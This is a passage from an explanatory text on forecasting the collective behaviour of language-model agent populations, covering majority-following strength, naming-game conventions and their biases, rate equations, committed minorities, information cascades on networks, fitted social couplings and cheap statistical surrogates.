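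These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, although *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Whether they apply to newer models depends on why β fell.

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the decline came from the social framing of the prompt and not from the models losing count in long lists. They tested this by asking the models to name the more frequent letter in a sequence. When each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time with 51 letters and 80% with 501. GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% and 75% of the time, although it followed majorities far more strongly in the main experiment.

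Itkin reached a different conclusion. When the prompt included the tally as well as the list, GPT-4o's β stopped falling with group size, so Itkin attributes the decline to having to turn a list into a count. Yet β also stayed flat when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common, without asking the agent to adopt one. The results are compatible if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support. In that case, assistants might bunch together much more if the store displayed "27 Saturday, 22 Sunday" above the list than if it displayed only the names.

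Measurements on newer models suggest that β does not always fall as the group grows. In their 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues compared groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Those agents chose between meaningful opinions, so the comparison with the earlier study is not exact. Itkin repeated the arbitrary choice on six models, using the original prompt. β fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed the majority so consistently at every group size that β stayed at the top of the range Itkin could measure.

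Itkin's critical sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they mark the group size at which β falls below 1. A β above 1 is the condition for any lasting majority, which is much weaker than the condition for complete agreement. By this standard, DeepSeek's model has no critical size. With β at 1.9, about 97% of its agents should end up on the same side however large the group is. But the condition for complete agreement, β > (ln N)/2, fails beyond about 45 agents. The store's queue is as bad at 97% as at 100%, but a group that needs every member to agree could not act at 97%.

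*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse biases in LLM populations, and that these effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents. A forecaster should therefore measure an agent's response with a list as long as the one the agents will see.

### Does critical size rise with ability?

De Marzo and colleagues also reported that critical size grows exponentially with a model's general ability, which they measured mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. They compared the results with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain, and concluded that the best models can coordinate in larger groups than people can without formal rules. But Dunbar's number doesn't measure how many strangers could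 agree on a letter after reading a list.

The evidence for the trend comes from at most eight models. De Marzo and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of the size measurements because of its cost, and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the fit because they had found only a lower bound. Itkin gives the correlation between critical size and MMLU as about 0.75. With eight independent models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation would run from about 0.1 to 0.95, but these models come from three families and so are not independent. Five other measures of ability showed a similar trend, but they add little evidence, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest.

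Other differences between the models could produce the same pattern. More capable models may have had more training in following instructions, or may be better at using long prompts. De Marzo and colleagues checked one alternative, the maximum prompt length a model accepts, and found that it correlated less strongly with β, at 0.49. With ten models, the interval around 0.49 runs from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the data can't show that ability is the better explanation. Any smooth trend also has large exceptions. The version of GPT-4o they tested came out a month after their version of GPT-4 Turbo, yet its critical size was less than a tenth as large.

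Comparing a larger and a smaller model from the same family removes some of these differences. De Marzo and colleagues did this in the 2026 study for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. The larger model had the higher β for most opinion pairs in each family, but the effect was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. These results support a link between model size and majority-following, but not an exponential law for group size. Itkin's newer models whose β does not fall with N would not fit such a law. A benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring β directly, which takes only 1,600 queries (200 for each of eight versions of the prompt).

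## Forecasting which convention a population will adopt

Agents may also need to agree when none of them can see what the whole group is doing. Suppose people resell the discounted televisions through their assistants, and two assistants negotiating a sale must either both include delivery in their prices or both leave it out. Either practice works as long as both sides follow it. If one practice spreads to all the assistants, it becomes a convention, a shared solution to a problem that has several equally good ones. No assistant sees everyone's choices, so the forecaster has to predict the convention from how one assistant responds to its own last few deals.

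### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game to language models. Each step of their version works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
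3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five interactions.

The prompt instructs each agent to maximise its own points. It describes a 100-round game with a single partner and does not mention the wider population or that the partner keeps changing, so no agent has a reason to aim for a group-wide convention.

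The program also shuffles the list of words for each agent, because agents that read the same list in the same order may agree only because they favor the same position in it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that with five models, agents matched on the first of ten listed names in all of the first 20 interactions. Those agents agreed before they had time to influence one another, so the no-interaction baseline would have predicted the result.

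### A bias that appears only in groups

Ashery and colleagues ran populations of 24 agents on four models, with agents choosing from ten letters. Each population settled on a single letter, as did larger ones of up to 200 agents. The responses of Llama 3.1 70B show why. After one match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after one mismatch it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time.

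It is harder to predict which letter a population will adopt. When Llama 3 70B agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which single agents also strongly preferred. But a population could also develop a preference when single agents had none. In the table, agents chose between Q and M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M with an empty memory | Populations settling on M, out of 40 |
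|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from 50%, although each comes from at least 5,000 trials. Ashery and colleagues call the populations' preference for M a collective bias. The evidence of this bias is weak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the preference among populations of the three Llama models.

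The bias comes from how agents respond to their past interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M, chooses M, the letter it saw last, 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chooses Q, the letter it saw last, only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely memories, the probability of choosing M is 51% in an agent's first interaction, 49% in its second and 56% in its third, so a forecaster who stopped testing after the second would have leaned towards Q, the wrong letter.

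Barrie and Törnberg, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), objected that the agents may be repeating what they learned in training. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models, which memorised research would not explain. Recognising the game could account for the agreement, but not for a preference for M over Q. The objection matters a great deal for conclusions about human societies but less for forecasting the agents themselves, because a measured response predicts the same outcome wherever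 it came from.

### Measuring every memory

Ashery and colleagues concluded that the collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, they and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras then showed that a forecaster can deduce it by testing an isolated agent with every memory it might have.

An agent and its partner each choose one of two words, so an interaction has four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers wrote a prompt, read the model's probabilities for the two words without generating an answer, and stored them in a table. In a simulation, each agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word at random with the stored probability, so simulating many thousands of agents requires no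 further queries to the model.

To check the method, the researchers compared stored probabilities for Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four of the 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. Simulated populations also closely matched populations of live agents in the three cases tested.

They then ran the game 1,000 times with 24 agents for each of eleven word pairs and four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The pairs came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Interaction changed the preferences of single agents in three ways:

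- **Amplified.** Single Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and the populations chose "Mexican" more often than the single agents did.
- **Created.** Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but most populations settled on "African".
- **Reversed.** Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

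The direction also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical preferences in all four models, but Phi-4 and QwQ populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". A standard naming-game model in which each agent has a fixed bias reproduces the amplification but not the difference in direction. An agent's initial preference, even if known exactly, is therefore not enough to forecast the convention.

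### The rate equation

For a very large population, the forecaster can calculate the outcome from the stored probabilities without a simulation. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that the Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M remembered only their last interaction. Ashery and colleagues measured the probability of choosing M in all four resulting states:

- 0.990 after playing M and seeing M;
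- 0.951 after playing Q and seeing M;
- 0.005 after playing M and seeing Q;
- 0.003 after playing Q and seeing Q.

Let p be the share of all choices that are M. Because pairs form at random, a share p² of agents have just played and seen M, p(1 − p) are in each of the two mixed states, and (1 − p)² have just played and seen Q. The population stops changing when

p = 0.990p² + (0.951 + 0.005)p(1 − p) + 0.003(1 − p)².

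The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.06, so 94% of choices would be Q. But the actual agents remembered five interactions, and all 40 of their populations settled on M. Leaving out the longer memories would therefore have produced a confident but incorrect forecast of Q.

The full calculation follows the same logic with all 1,365 states:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k. The product x_i x_j is the probability that an agent with memory i meets a partner with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that their choices leave the first agent with memory k. P_k(i, j) follows from the table. For example, if the two agents choose the first word with probabilities q(i) and q(j), they both choose it with probability q(i)q(j). The first agent then adds that match to its memory and, if the memory was full, drops the oldest interaction.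 The double sum is the rate at which agents arrive at memory k. The term −x_k accounts for agents leaving it, since every interaction updates the memory.

At a fixed point, as many agents acquire each memory as lose it, so the share of agents holding each memory stays constant. Complete agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only that word always chooses it. The fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven word pairs, so stability alone does not show which word the population will adopt.

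Which convention a population adopts depends on where it starts. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points that lead the population to it. The agents in these experiments all start with empty memories, and for GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", that starting point lies in the basin of "African". A large population that started in agreement on "White" would keep it, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that in such cases large populations never reach that agreement from the usual starting conditions.

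### Why large populations are easier to predict

The equation describes an infinitely large population, and small ones can end up elsewhere. The share of GPT-4o populations that settled on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. (The 2025 preprint gave 63% for three agents.)

In a small population, a few early coincidences can decide the outcome. If ten neutral agents each make a first choice, the share choosing "White" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. That can be enough to start a population converging on "White", and agents that match then repeat the word. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is 1.6 points. Nearly every kind of memory then occurs about as often as the equation predicts, and small asymmetries in how agents respond to those memories push every run in the same direction.

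The population size at which chance stops mattering was two agents for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Below that size, the best forecast is a probability for each word, which the forecaster can estimate by running the stored responses many times. Above it, solving the equation once is enough.

This is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that large groups often fail to agree. Their agents read the whole group's choices, and for several models the majority force, β, weakened as the list of choices grew. In the naming game, an agent reads about five interactions whether the population has 24 members or 100,000, so its response function stays the same.

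The two experiments also define agreement differently. With β = 2.5, a group of 1,000 would typically have about seven dissenters, which De Marzo and colleagues would count as a failure to agree. But random pairs from that group would match almost 99% of the time, and the naming-game researchers require only 98% of recent interactions to match.

Some large populations fail to agree even in the naming game. Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", reached agreement in small groups but remained mixed in large ones. The equation accounts for this, because agreement on either word is not firmly stable for these pairs. Whether a large population can agree therefore depends on the response function, including how reliably an agent keeps using a word when it has seen only that word.

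### Overturning a convention

A committed minority is a group of agents that always choose the same option, whatever their partners do. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and looked for the smallest committed minority that would convert the rest to the other letter.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
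| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In experiments with people, the critical share was about 25%, but the table shows that no single percentage applies to language models. The individual figures are rough because each condition was run only ten times, or three for Llama 3 70B.

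In larger simulations, the critical share also depends on the model and on which word the population already uses. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the stored responses for the eleven word pairs in populations of 10,000. When every agent could meet every other, the median share needed to overturn the population's preferred word ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ. The median share needed to overturn the other word ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 26% for Phi-4.

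The rate equation can predict these shares too. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) adds committed agents to it as a group whose memory never changes. As simulated populations grew, the critical share settled at a stable value, which the equation reproduced. For one pair of words and a small DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could overturn one convention, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Flint and colleagues also found that a minority can sometimes succeed with fewer committed agents in total by first moving the population to a third word. Fewer than 10% of such detours had this advantage over the direct route, but a forecaster who tests only direct challenges would miss them.

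### The cost of a complete test

Testing an agent with an empty memory covers only one of 1,365 possible states, and no agent returns to that state after its first interaction. Testing every state takes few queries if the forecaster can read the model's probabilities. If the developer provides only the chosen words, estimating the probabilities with 200 queries per state takes 273,000 queries for each pair of words. The number of states also rises steeply with the number of words. With ten words, each interaction has 100 possible outcomes, so a memory of five interactions has about 10 billion possible states. With that many states, simulating a population of live agents is more practical because it queries the model only about memories that actually occur.

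A complete table is also valid only for the prompt that produced it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* also tested agents that sent short justifications with their words. Interaction still created biases that grew stronger with population size, but the paper did not establish whether interaction still reversed biases. All the agents in a population also ran on the same model. If the assistants reselling televisions came from several developers, the forecaster would need a table for each model and the share of assistants running on each one.

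## Forecasting when agents see only their neighbours

In the naming game, agents meet at random, so an agent's recent partners are a fair sample of the whole population. Many real agents will instead deal repeatedly with the same few others. Suppose each assistant can forward the store's television offer to the assistants of its user's friends, and is more likely to do so once some of those assistants have forwarded it. One user has five friends and another has 100. How far the offer travels depends on who is connected to whom and on how each assistant responds to its contacts. When sharing prompts more sharing like this, it is called an information cascade.

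### An experiment on sharing posts

Baumann and Starnini tested whether measurements of a single agent can predict such cascades. Their 1,000 agents all ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and were connected in one of three ways:

- a sparse random network, with an average of two contacts per agent;
- a denser random network, with an average of five;
- a hub network, in which most agents had three to five contacts but a few had dozens, and occasionally more than 100.

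At the start, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents had shared a political post. Each other agent received a prompt once at least one of its contacts had shared the post. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement and gave the number of accounts it followed that supported the post. An agent that declined to share got another chance each time one more contact shared, and no agent could undo its share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

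To predict the result, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have. They tested 147 values of k up to 155, with 200 queries for each combination of m and k. The probability depended on more than the fraction of contacts that had shared. It was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 had, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

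An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. Standard threshold models assume that an agent needs either a fixed number or a fixed fraction of its contacts to share first, so they do not describe these agents.

### From one decision to many

An agent with several sharing contacts has had several chances to share, so f understates how likely it is to have shared by the end. Suppose that three of an assistant's contacts forward the offer one after another, and that its probability of forwarding is 0.1 after the first, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.25. The probability that it has forwarded the offer is therefore about 0.75, which is higher than any of the three separate probabilities. In general,

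F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)],

or F = 1 − Π(1 − f) for short.

F also gives the distribution of hidden thresholds with which these agents behave like Granovetter's crowd. In the example, 10% of assistants behave as if they had a threshold of one contact, 27% two and 38% three, while the remaining 25% need more than three or never share. Because each threshold stays fixed, the order in which contacts share does not affect who ends up sharing.

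### Finding the tipping point

The forecaster must still work out how many of a typical agent's contacts will share. This depends on q, the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link is a sharer. That agent is a sharer if it was among the initial sharers, or if enough of its other contacts have shared to persuade it. Each of those contacts is also at the end of a link, so it too shares with probability q. The self-consistency equation therefore requires q to equal the probability that the agent shares when each of its other contacts shares with probability q. The forecaster solves it by repeated substitution, as in the majority-following calculation, starting with q at zero.

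For example, suppose every assistant has four contacts, and the probability that it has forwarded the offer is 0.1 once one contact has, 0.8 once two have and 1 once three have. If 9% of assistants forward the offer at the start, q rises from 0.09 to 0.13, then to 0.15, and settles at 0.21. About 28% of assistants end up forwarding it. If 11% forward it at the start, q keeps rising and all assistants end up forwarding it. The tipping point is a starting share of about 10%.

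Baumann and Starnini made the same calculation with the measured responses. The table gives the initial fraction of sharers at which half of the population ends up sharing.

| Post | Probability of sharing after 1 of 3 contacts | Sparse network | Denser network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | over 30% | 21% | 13% |
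| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

The first three posts spread most easily on the hub network and least easily on the sparse one. The gun post was the exception because a single sharing contact was usually enough to persuade an agent with few contacts. On the sparse network, each new sharer of the gun post persuaded an average of 0.79 others on its own, compared with at most 0.33 for the other posts. At that rate, a chain started by one agent still dies out, but even a few initial sharers can start chains that meet and reinforce one another.

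The calculation agreed well with the full simulations, in which the language model made every decision. On the denser network, the simulated tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the four posts, and the calculated ones ranged from 5.8% to 21.1%. On the hub network, the calculation slightly underestimated the tipping points, giving a range of 4.4% to 13.3%, compared with 5.6% to 14.7% in the simulations.

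### Leaving out the number of contacts

Using a single response curve for every agent takes less measurement, but it can underestimate tipping points. Baumann and Starnini measured how agents respond to the fraction of their contacts who share a post, then averaged the curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in each network. On the hub network, the averaged curve predicted that every post would spread to most agents if 1% or less of them shared it initially, but the true tipping points were several times higher.

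This happened because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, however many agents had it. Only 11% of agents on the hub network had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94% of the weight. Few forecasters would choose such an average, so this error is a poor guide to how wrong a more careful forecast would be. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents have it reduced the average error in the final share from 14 percentage points to 9. Weighting it by how often a link leads to an agent with that many contacts reduced the error to 7.6 points. Both weightings made some forecasts worse.

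Forecasts were worse still when they used the response measured in the largest group, where each agent had 155 contacts. If the forecaster applied that response to the fraction of contacts sharing a post, every post was predicted to spread widely from an initial share of 0.5%. If the forecaster applied it to the number of contacts sharing, no post was predicted to spread, because an agent with four contacts can never see the dozen or more sharers needed to persuade an agent with 155. Measurements from well-mixed groups, such as those used to estimate the majority force, may therefore be of little use on a network.

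Multiplying a forecast based on the average response by a single correction factor for the network does not work, because the direction of the error depends on the post. For the gun post on the sparse network, the averaged response gave a sharing probability of 0.45 when one contact in three had shared, but the measured value was 0.82. The forecast therefore missed a cascade that reached most of the network. For the same post on the other networks, it predicted too much spreading.

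The size of the error is also hard to guess. Baumann and Starnini showed that it is approximately a weighted sum of the errors in F at each combination of m and k, where the weights depend on how often the cascade puts an agent in that situation. An error about agents with 50 sharing contacts doesn't affect the forecast if no agent ever has that many. On the denser network, the number of contacts affected responses to three of the posts almost equally overall, but the resulting errors were 3.7, 7.3 and 11.3 percentage points. Small errors grow close to a tipping point. If each extra sharer leads to 0.9 more on average, an initial error of one agent becomes an error of ten.

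### What the agreement depends on

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement between the measured response and the full simulations is expected. Their agents had no memory and saw nothing that varied except m and k, so f described them completely. Even so, the post about the police spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than its measured response predicted. The agreement is less informative than how badly the forecast fails when it leaves out just one of the two numbers. Baumann and Starnini tested only one language model and one prompt.

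The formula for F would be wrong for agents with memory, because it treats each decision as independent of the last. In the earlier example, if an assistant that had declined once always declined again, only the first exposure would count, and its probability of forwarding the offer would be 0.1 instead of 0.75. The calculation also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to one another, an assumption that friendship networks would violate, since a person's friends often know each other.

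Measuring the response also takes many queries, about two million for each post, and the number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. An agent in a full simulation answers at most about once per contact, so 100 runs on the denser network need no more than about 500,000 queries. If the store only wants a forecast for one network and one starting point, it would do better to simulate the assistants directly. Measurement is the better choice when the store wants to compare many networks or starting points, since these need no further queries.

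Even with the right response function, a forecast can be wrong if it accounts for how many neighbours agents have but not whether they keep the same ones. Passaro and colleagues found that the large Llama populations that had failed to agree on "old" or "young" in the naming game could do so on fixed networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours. When they kept each agent's number of neighbours the same but let the neighbours themselves change, none of 300 runs reached agreement at any population size.

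### Groups that exchange arguments

Agents that talk to one another respond to more than the number of neighbours holding each view. El and colleagues tested every combination of four language models, 60 questions and ten networks four times, which made 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each run for eight rounds. Forty of the questions were mathematics problems with two possible answers, and each agent had the worked solution to a different problem as its expertise. The other 20 were political statements, which each agent judged in the character of a person described in a short profile.

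Every link was either friendly or unfriendly. In each round, an agent read its contacts' latest messages, grouped by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the sender. It then answered five times, took the majority answer as its position, and sent its contacts a two-sentence message.

El and colleagues described these groups with an equation from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy. Here, low energy means little social pressure:

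E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i g_i s_i.

The position of agent i, s_i, is either +1 or −1. J_ij is +1 for a friendly link, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if the two agents are not connected. The agent's own leaning is g_i, which El and colleagues estimated from its profile and the question. Two friends who agree lower the energy by one, and two who disagree raise it by one. (The ½ is needed because the double sum counts every pair twice.) If agents tend to choose the position with less pressure, but not always, the probability that agent i chooses +1 is

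P = σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of social influence.

This equation assumes that an unfriendly contact repels an agent as strongly as a friendly one attracts it, and it often predicted little better than chance. El and colleagues therefore used three strengths, or couplings: β₀ for the pull of any contact, β⁺ for the extra pull of a friendly one, and β⁻ for the push of an unfriendly one. A friendly contact's position then has a weight of β₀ + β⁺, and an unfriendly contact's has a weight of β₀ − β⁻. Suppose these weights are 2 and 0.5, and an agent's own leaning is −1. If two friendly contacts say yes and an unfriendly one says no, the total is 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the agent says yes with a probability of about 92%.

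In the fitted equations, the friendly weight was between 0.99 and 3.03. The unfriendly weight was never above 0.73, but it was positive in six of the eight combinations of language model and question type. Agents therefore usually moved slightly towards the positions of contacts they had been told they tended to disagree with. This helps explain why groups more often reached a clear majority than split into lasting camps.

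### How well the couplings predict

El and colleagues fitted the couplings on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. They compared the results with persistence (assuming no change), a no-interaction baseline that used only the agent's profile and the question, and a mean-field rule based on the group's average position.

Most agents keep their position from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change can score well without predicting any switches. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for four groups of agents: those that switch to +1, switch to −1, stay at +1 and stay at −1. The no-change rule is right about every agent that stays and wrong about every agent that switches, so it scores 50% one step ahead.

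The table gives results for new questions on random networks that El and colleagues had not used for fitting. In a rollout, the rule starts from the agents' initial positions and forecasts all eight rounds using its own earlier predictions.

| Language model and questions | Three couplings, one step | Three couplings, rollout | Mean-field, rollout | Persistence, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, political | 86.3% | 77.2% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
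| Gemma 3n, political | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, political | 78.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 80.8% | 69.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 80.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 85.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 76.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 56.8% |

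The three couplings scored between 75% and 86% one step ahead, but only between 61% and 77% in rollouts, where early mistakes affect later predictions. In rollouts, they beat the mean-field rule by 20 points for GPT-4o mini on political statements, but by almost nothing for Gemma and Llama on mathematics. By ordinary accuracy, their rollouts did worse than at least one simple baseline in six of the eight cases. The couplings are clearly useful for predicting which agents will change position next, but much less useful for predicting each agent's position several rounds later.

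The couplings fitted to GPT-4o mini on random networks carried over fairly well to two types of grid and a third, more regular kind of network. They scored between 85% and 98% one step ahead and between 60% and 89% on rollouts. A later reanalysis, Itkin's *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), found that knowing the neighbours' positions always improved predictions of individuals, but the benefit for group forecasts depended on the test conditions.

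El and colleagues also ran groups of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both released in 2026. The three couplings scored 82% one step ahead on political statements and 80% on mathematics. In rollouts they scored 70% and 67%, and the mean-field rule did better on mathematics, at 71%. El and colleagues fitted new couplings for these groups and tested them on the same network, with one run per question. So the same form of equation seems to suit newer models, but there is no evidence that couplings measured on one model apply to another.

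Some changes had a consistent direction. On mathematics, friendly contacts that had the correct answer were more influential than those that had the wrong one, and groups tended to become more accurate. On political statements, groups running on three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of GPT-4o mini groups with a right-leaning majority was 30% at the start and rose to 37%, so a forecaster could not have inferred the direction of the drift from these groups' starting positions.

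### An agent's own leaning

Agreement may have little to do with influence if every agent already leans the same way. De Nobili's experiment on label preferences, in which each agent saw four neighbours, separates the two. De Nobili placed the agents on a square grid, used three small open models and swapped the words "yes" and "no" in half of the runs. The fitted equation was

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2(h + Jk),

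where P is the probability of choosing the first state and k is the number of neighbours in that state minus the number in the other. The agent's own leaning is h, and J is its response to each neighbour. With Llama 3.1 8B at its least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35, which is why its agents usually said yes even when all four neighbours said no.

In the other two models, the agents' own leanings also outweighed their response to neighbours. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero throughout, so the agents barely responded to one another. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference". When a hundred agents agree for this reason, their agreement provides little more evidence than asking one agent a hundred times.

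The third model was Mistral 7B, which Baumann and Starnini also used. On De Nobili's grid, nearly all its agents ended in the same state at every level of randomness, mostly because the model already leaned towards that state. In Baumann and Starnini's sharing experiment, its agents almost never shared a post when few of their contacts had, and almost always did when all of them had. The main difference between the experiments is the prompt. De Nobili asked only what state the agent would like to have, while Baumann and Starnini described a post, an audience and a goal. The balance between an agent's own leaning and its neighbours' influence therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

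### Why identical groups end differently

When agents have no strong leaning and respond strongly to one another, two groups with the same members, network and question can end up on opposite sides. El and colleagues ran each group four times to check. They sorted the runs into five outcomes, according to whether the group started with a clear majority and whether that majority lasted, dissolved or changed sides. Repeats of the same group often had different outcomes. El and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which agents gave varied answers, and the repeats would probably have agreed more often on less contentious ones.

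A simple model shows how chance can decide the result. Suppose two televisions start with one recommendation each, and every new assistant recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far. After 1,000 assistants, every possible split of their recommendations is equally likely, so 1,000 to 0 is as likely as 500 to 500. The same is true after a million. Adding more assistants does not average out the early choices, because those choices stay in the count.

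Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, observed a similar effect with 13 language models. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which of those to recommend. In some populations, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each model, they ran eight separate populations of 720 agents with the songs in random order and the counts displayed, and eight more with the most recommended songs at the top.

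Without the counts, two populations of the same model gave each song almost the same share of recommendations, but with the counts, the shares differed much more. In models that do not reason at length before answering, the differences were on average more than twice as large as among people in the original experiment. Reasoning models were closer to people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the most popular songs came first.

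The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among agents that chose independently, without seeing counts, did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when songs were in random order, and for all 13 when songs were ranked by popularity.

The song results appear to contradict those from the naming game, where early coincidences mattered less in larger populations. But naming-game agents remember only their last five interactions, while the song counts include every early recommendation. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes both possibilities. In one regime, agents treat one another's arbitrary choices as evidence, and the final agreement is effectively a lottery. In the other, weak biases that all agents share determine the outcome. Which regime applies depends on population size, how much agents communicate,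 how quickly they adapt and how uncertain they are.

When an outcome is partly random, a forecaster can still predict how often each result will occur. El and colleagues simulated their groups from the agents' actual initial positions, drawing each later choice at random with the probability given by the three couplings. The predicted shares of the five outcomes differed from the actual shares by an average of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for political statements. The largest error was about ten points. The simulated agents changed their minds too often, but these errors mostly cancelled out across a group. The result would be easier to judge against a simple baseline, such as the mix of outcomes on the training questions. The store might use this method to forecast that an offer will spread through a city in 30% of cases, which is enough to decide how many televisions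 to stock but not to predict whether a particular offer will spread.

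## Replacing language-model agents with cheap statistical copies

To forecast how often an offer will spread, the store needs many runs of the same population. Itkin notes that a single run with 1,000 live LLM agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. At $20 a run, the 3,000 crash-free runs needed to conclude that the probability of a crash is below 0.1% would cost $60,000. A forecaster can avoid most of this cost by replacing each agent with a surrogate, a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's recorded decisions.

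The table of stored responses in the naming game was an unusually complete surrogate. Most agents can face too many situations to list in a table, so the forecaster instead fits a curve with a few parameters.

### Building a surrogate

Itkin built surrogates for the LLM agents that play households in the simulated economy EconAgent. The procedure had three steps:

1. Give EconAgent's own prompts to a language model, here DeepSeek's chat model, and record a few thousand decisions under varied conditions.
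2. Fit one equation for working and one for consumption. Each has six parameters: a constant, and weights for the interest rate, a price signal and three other variables.
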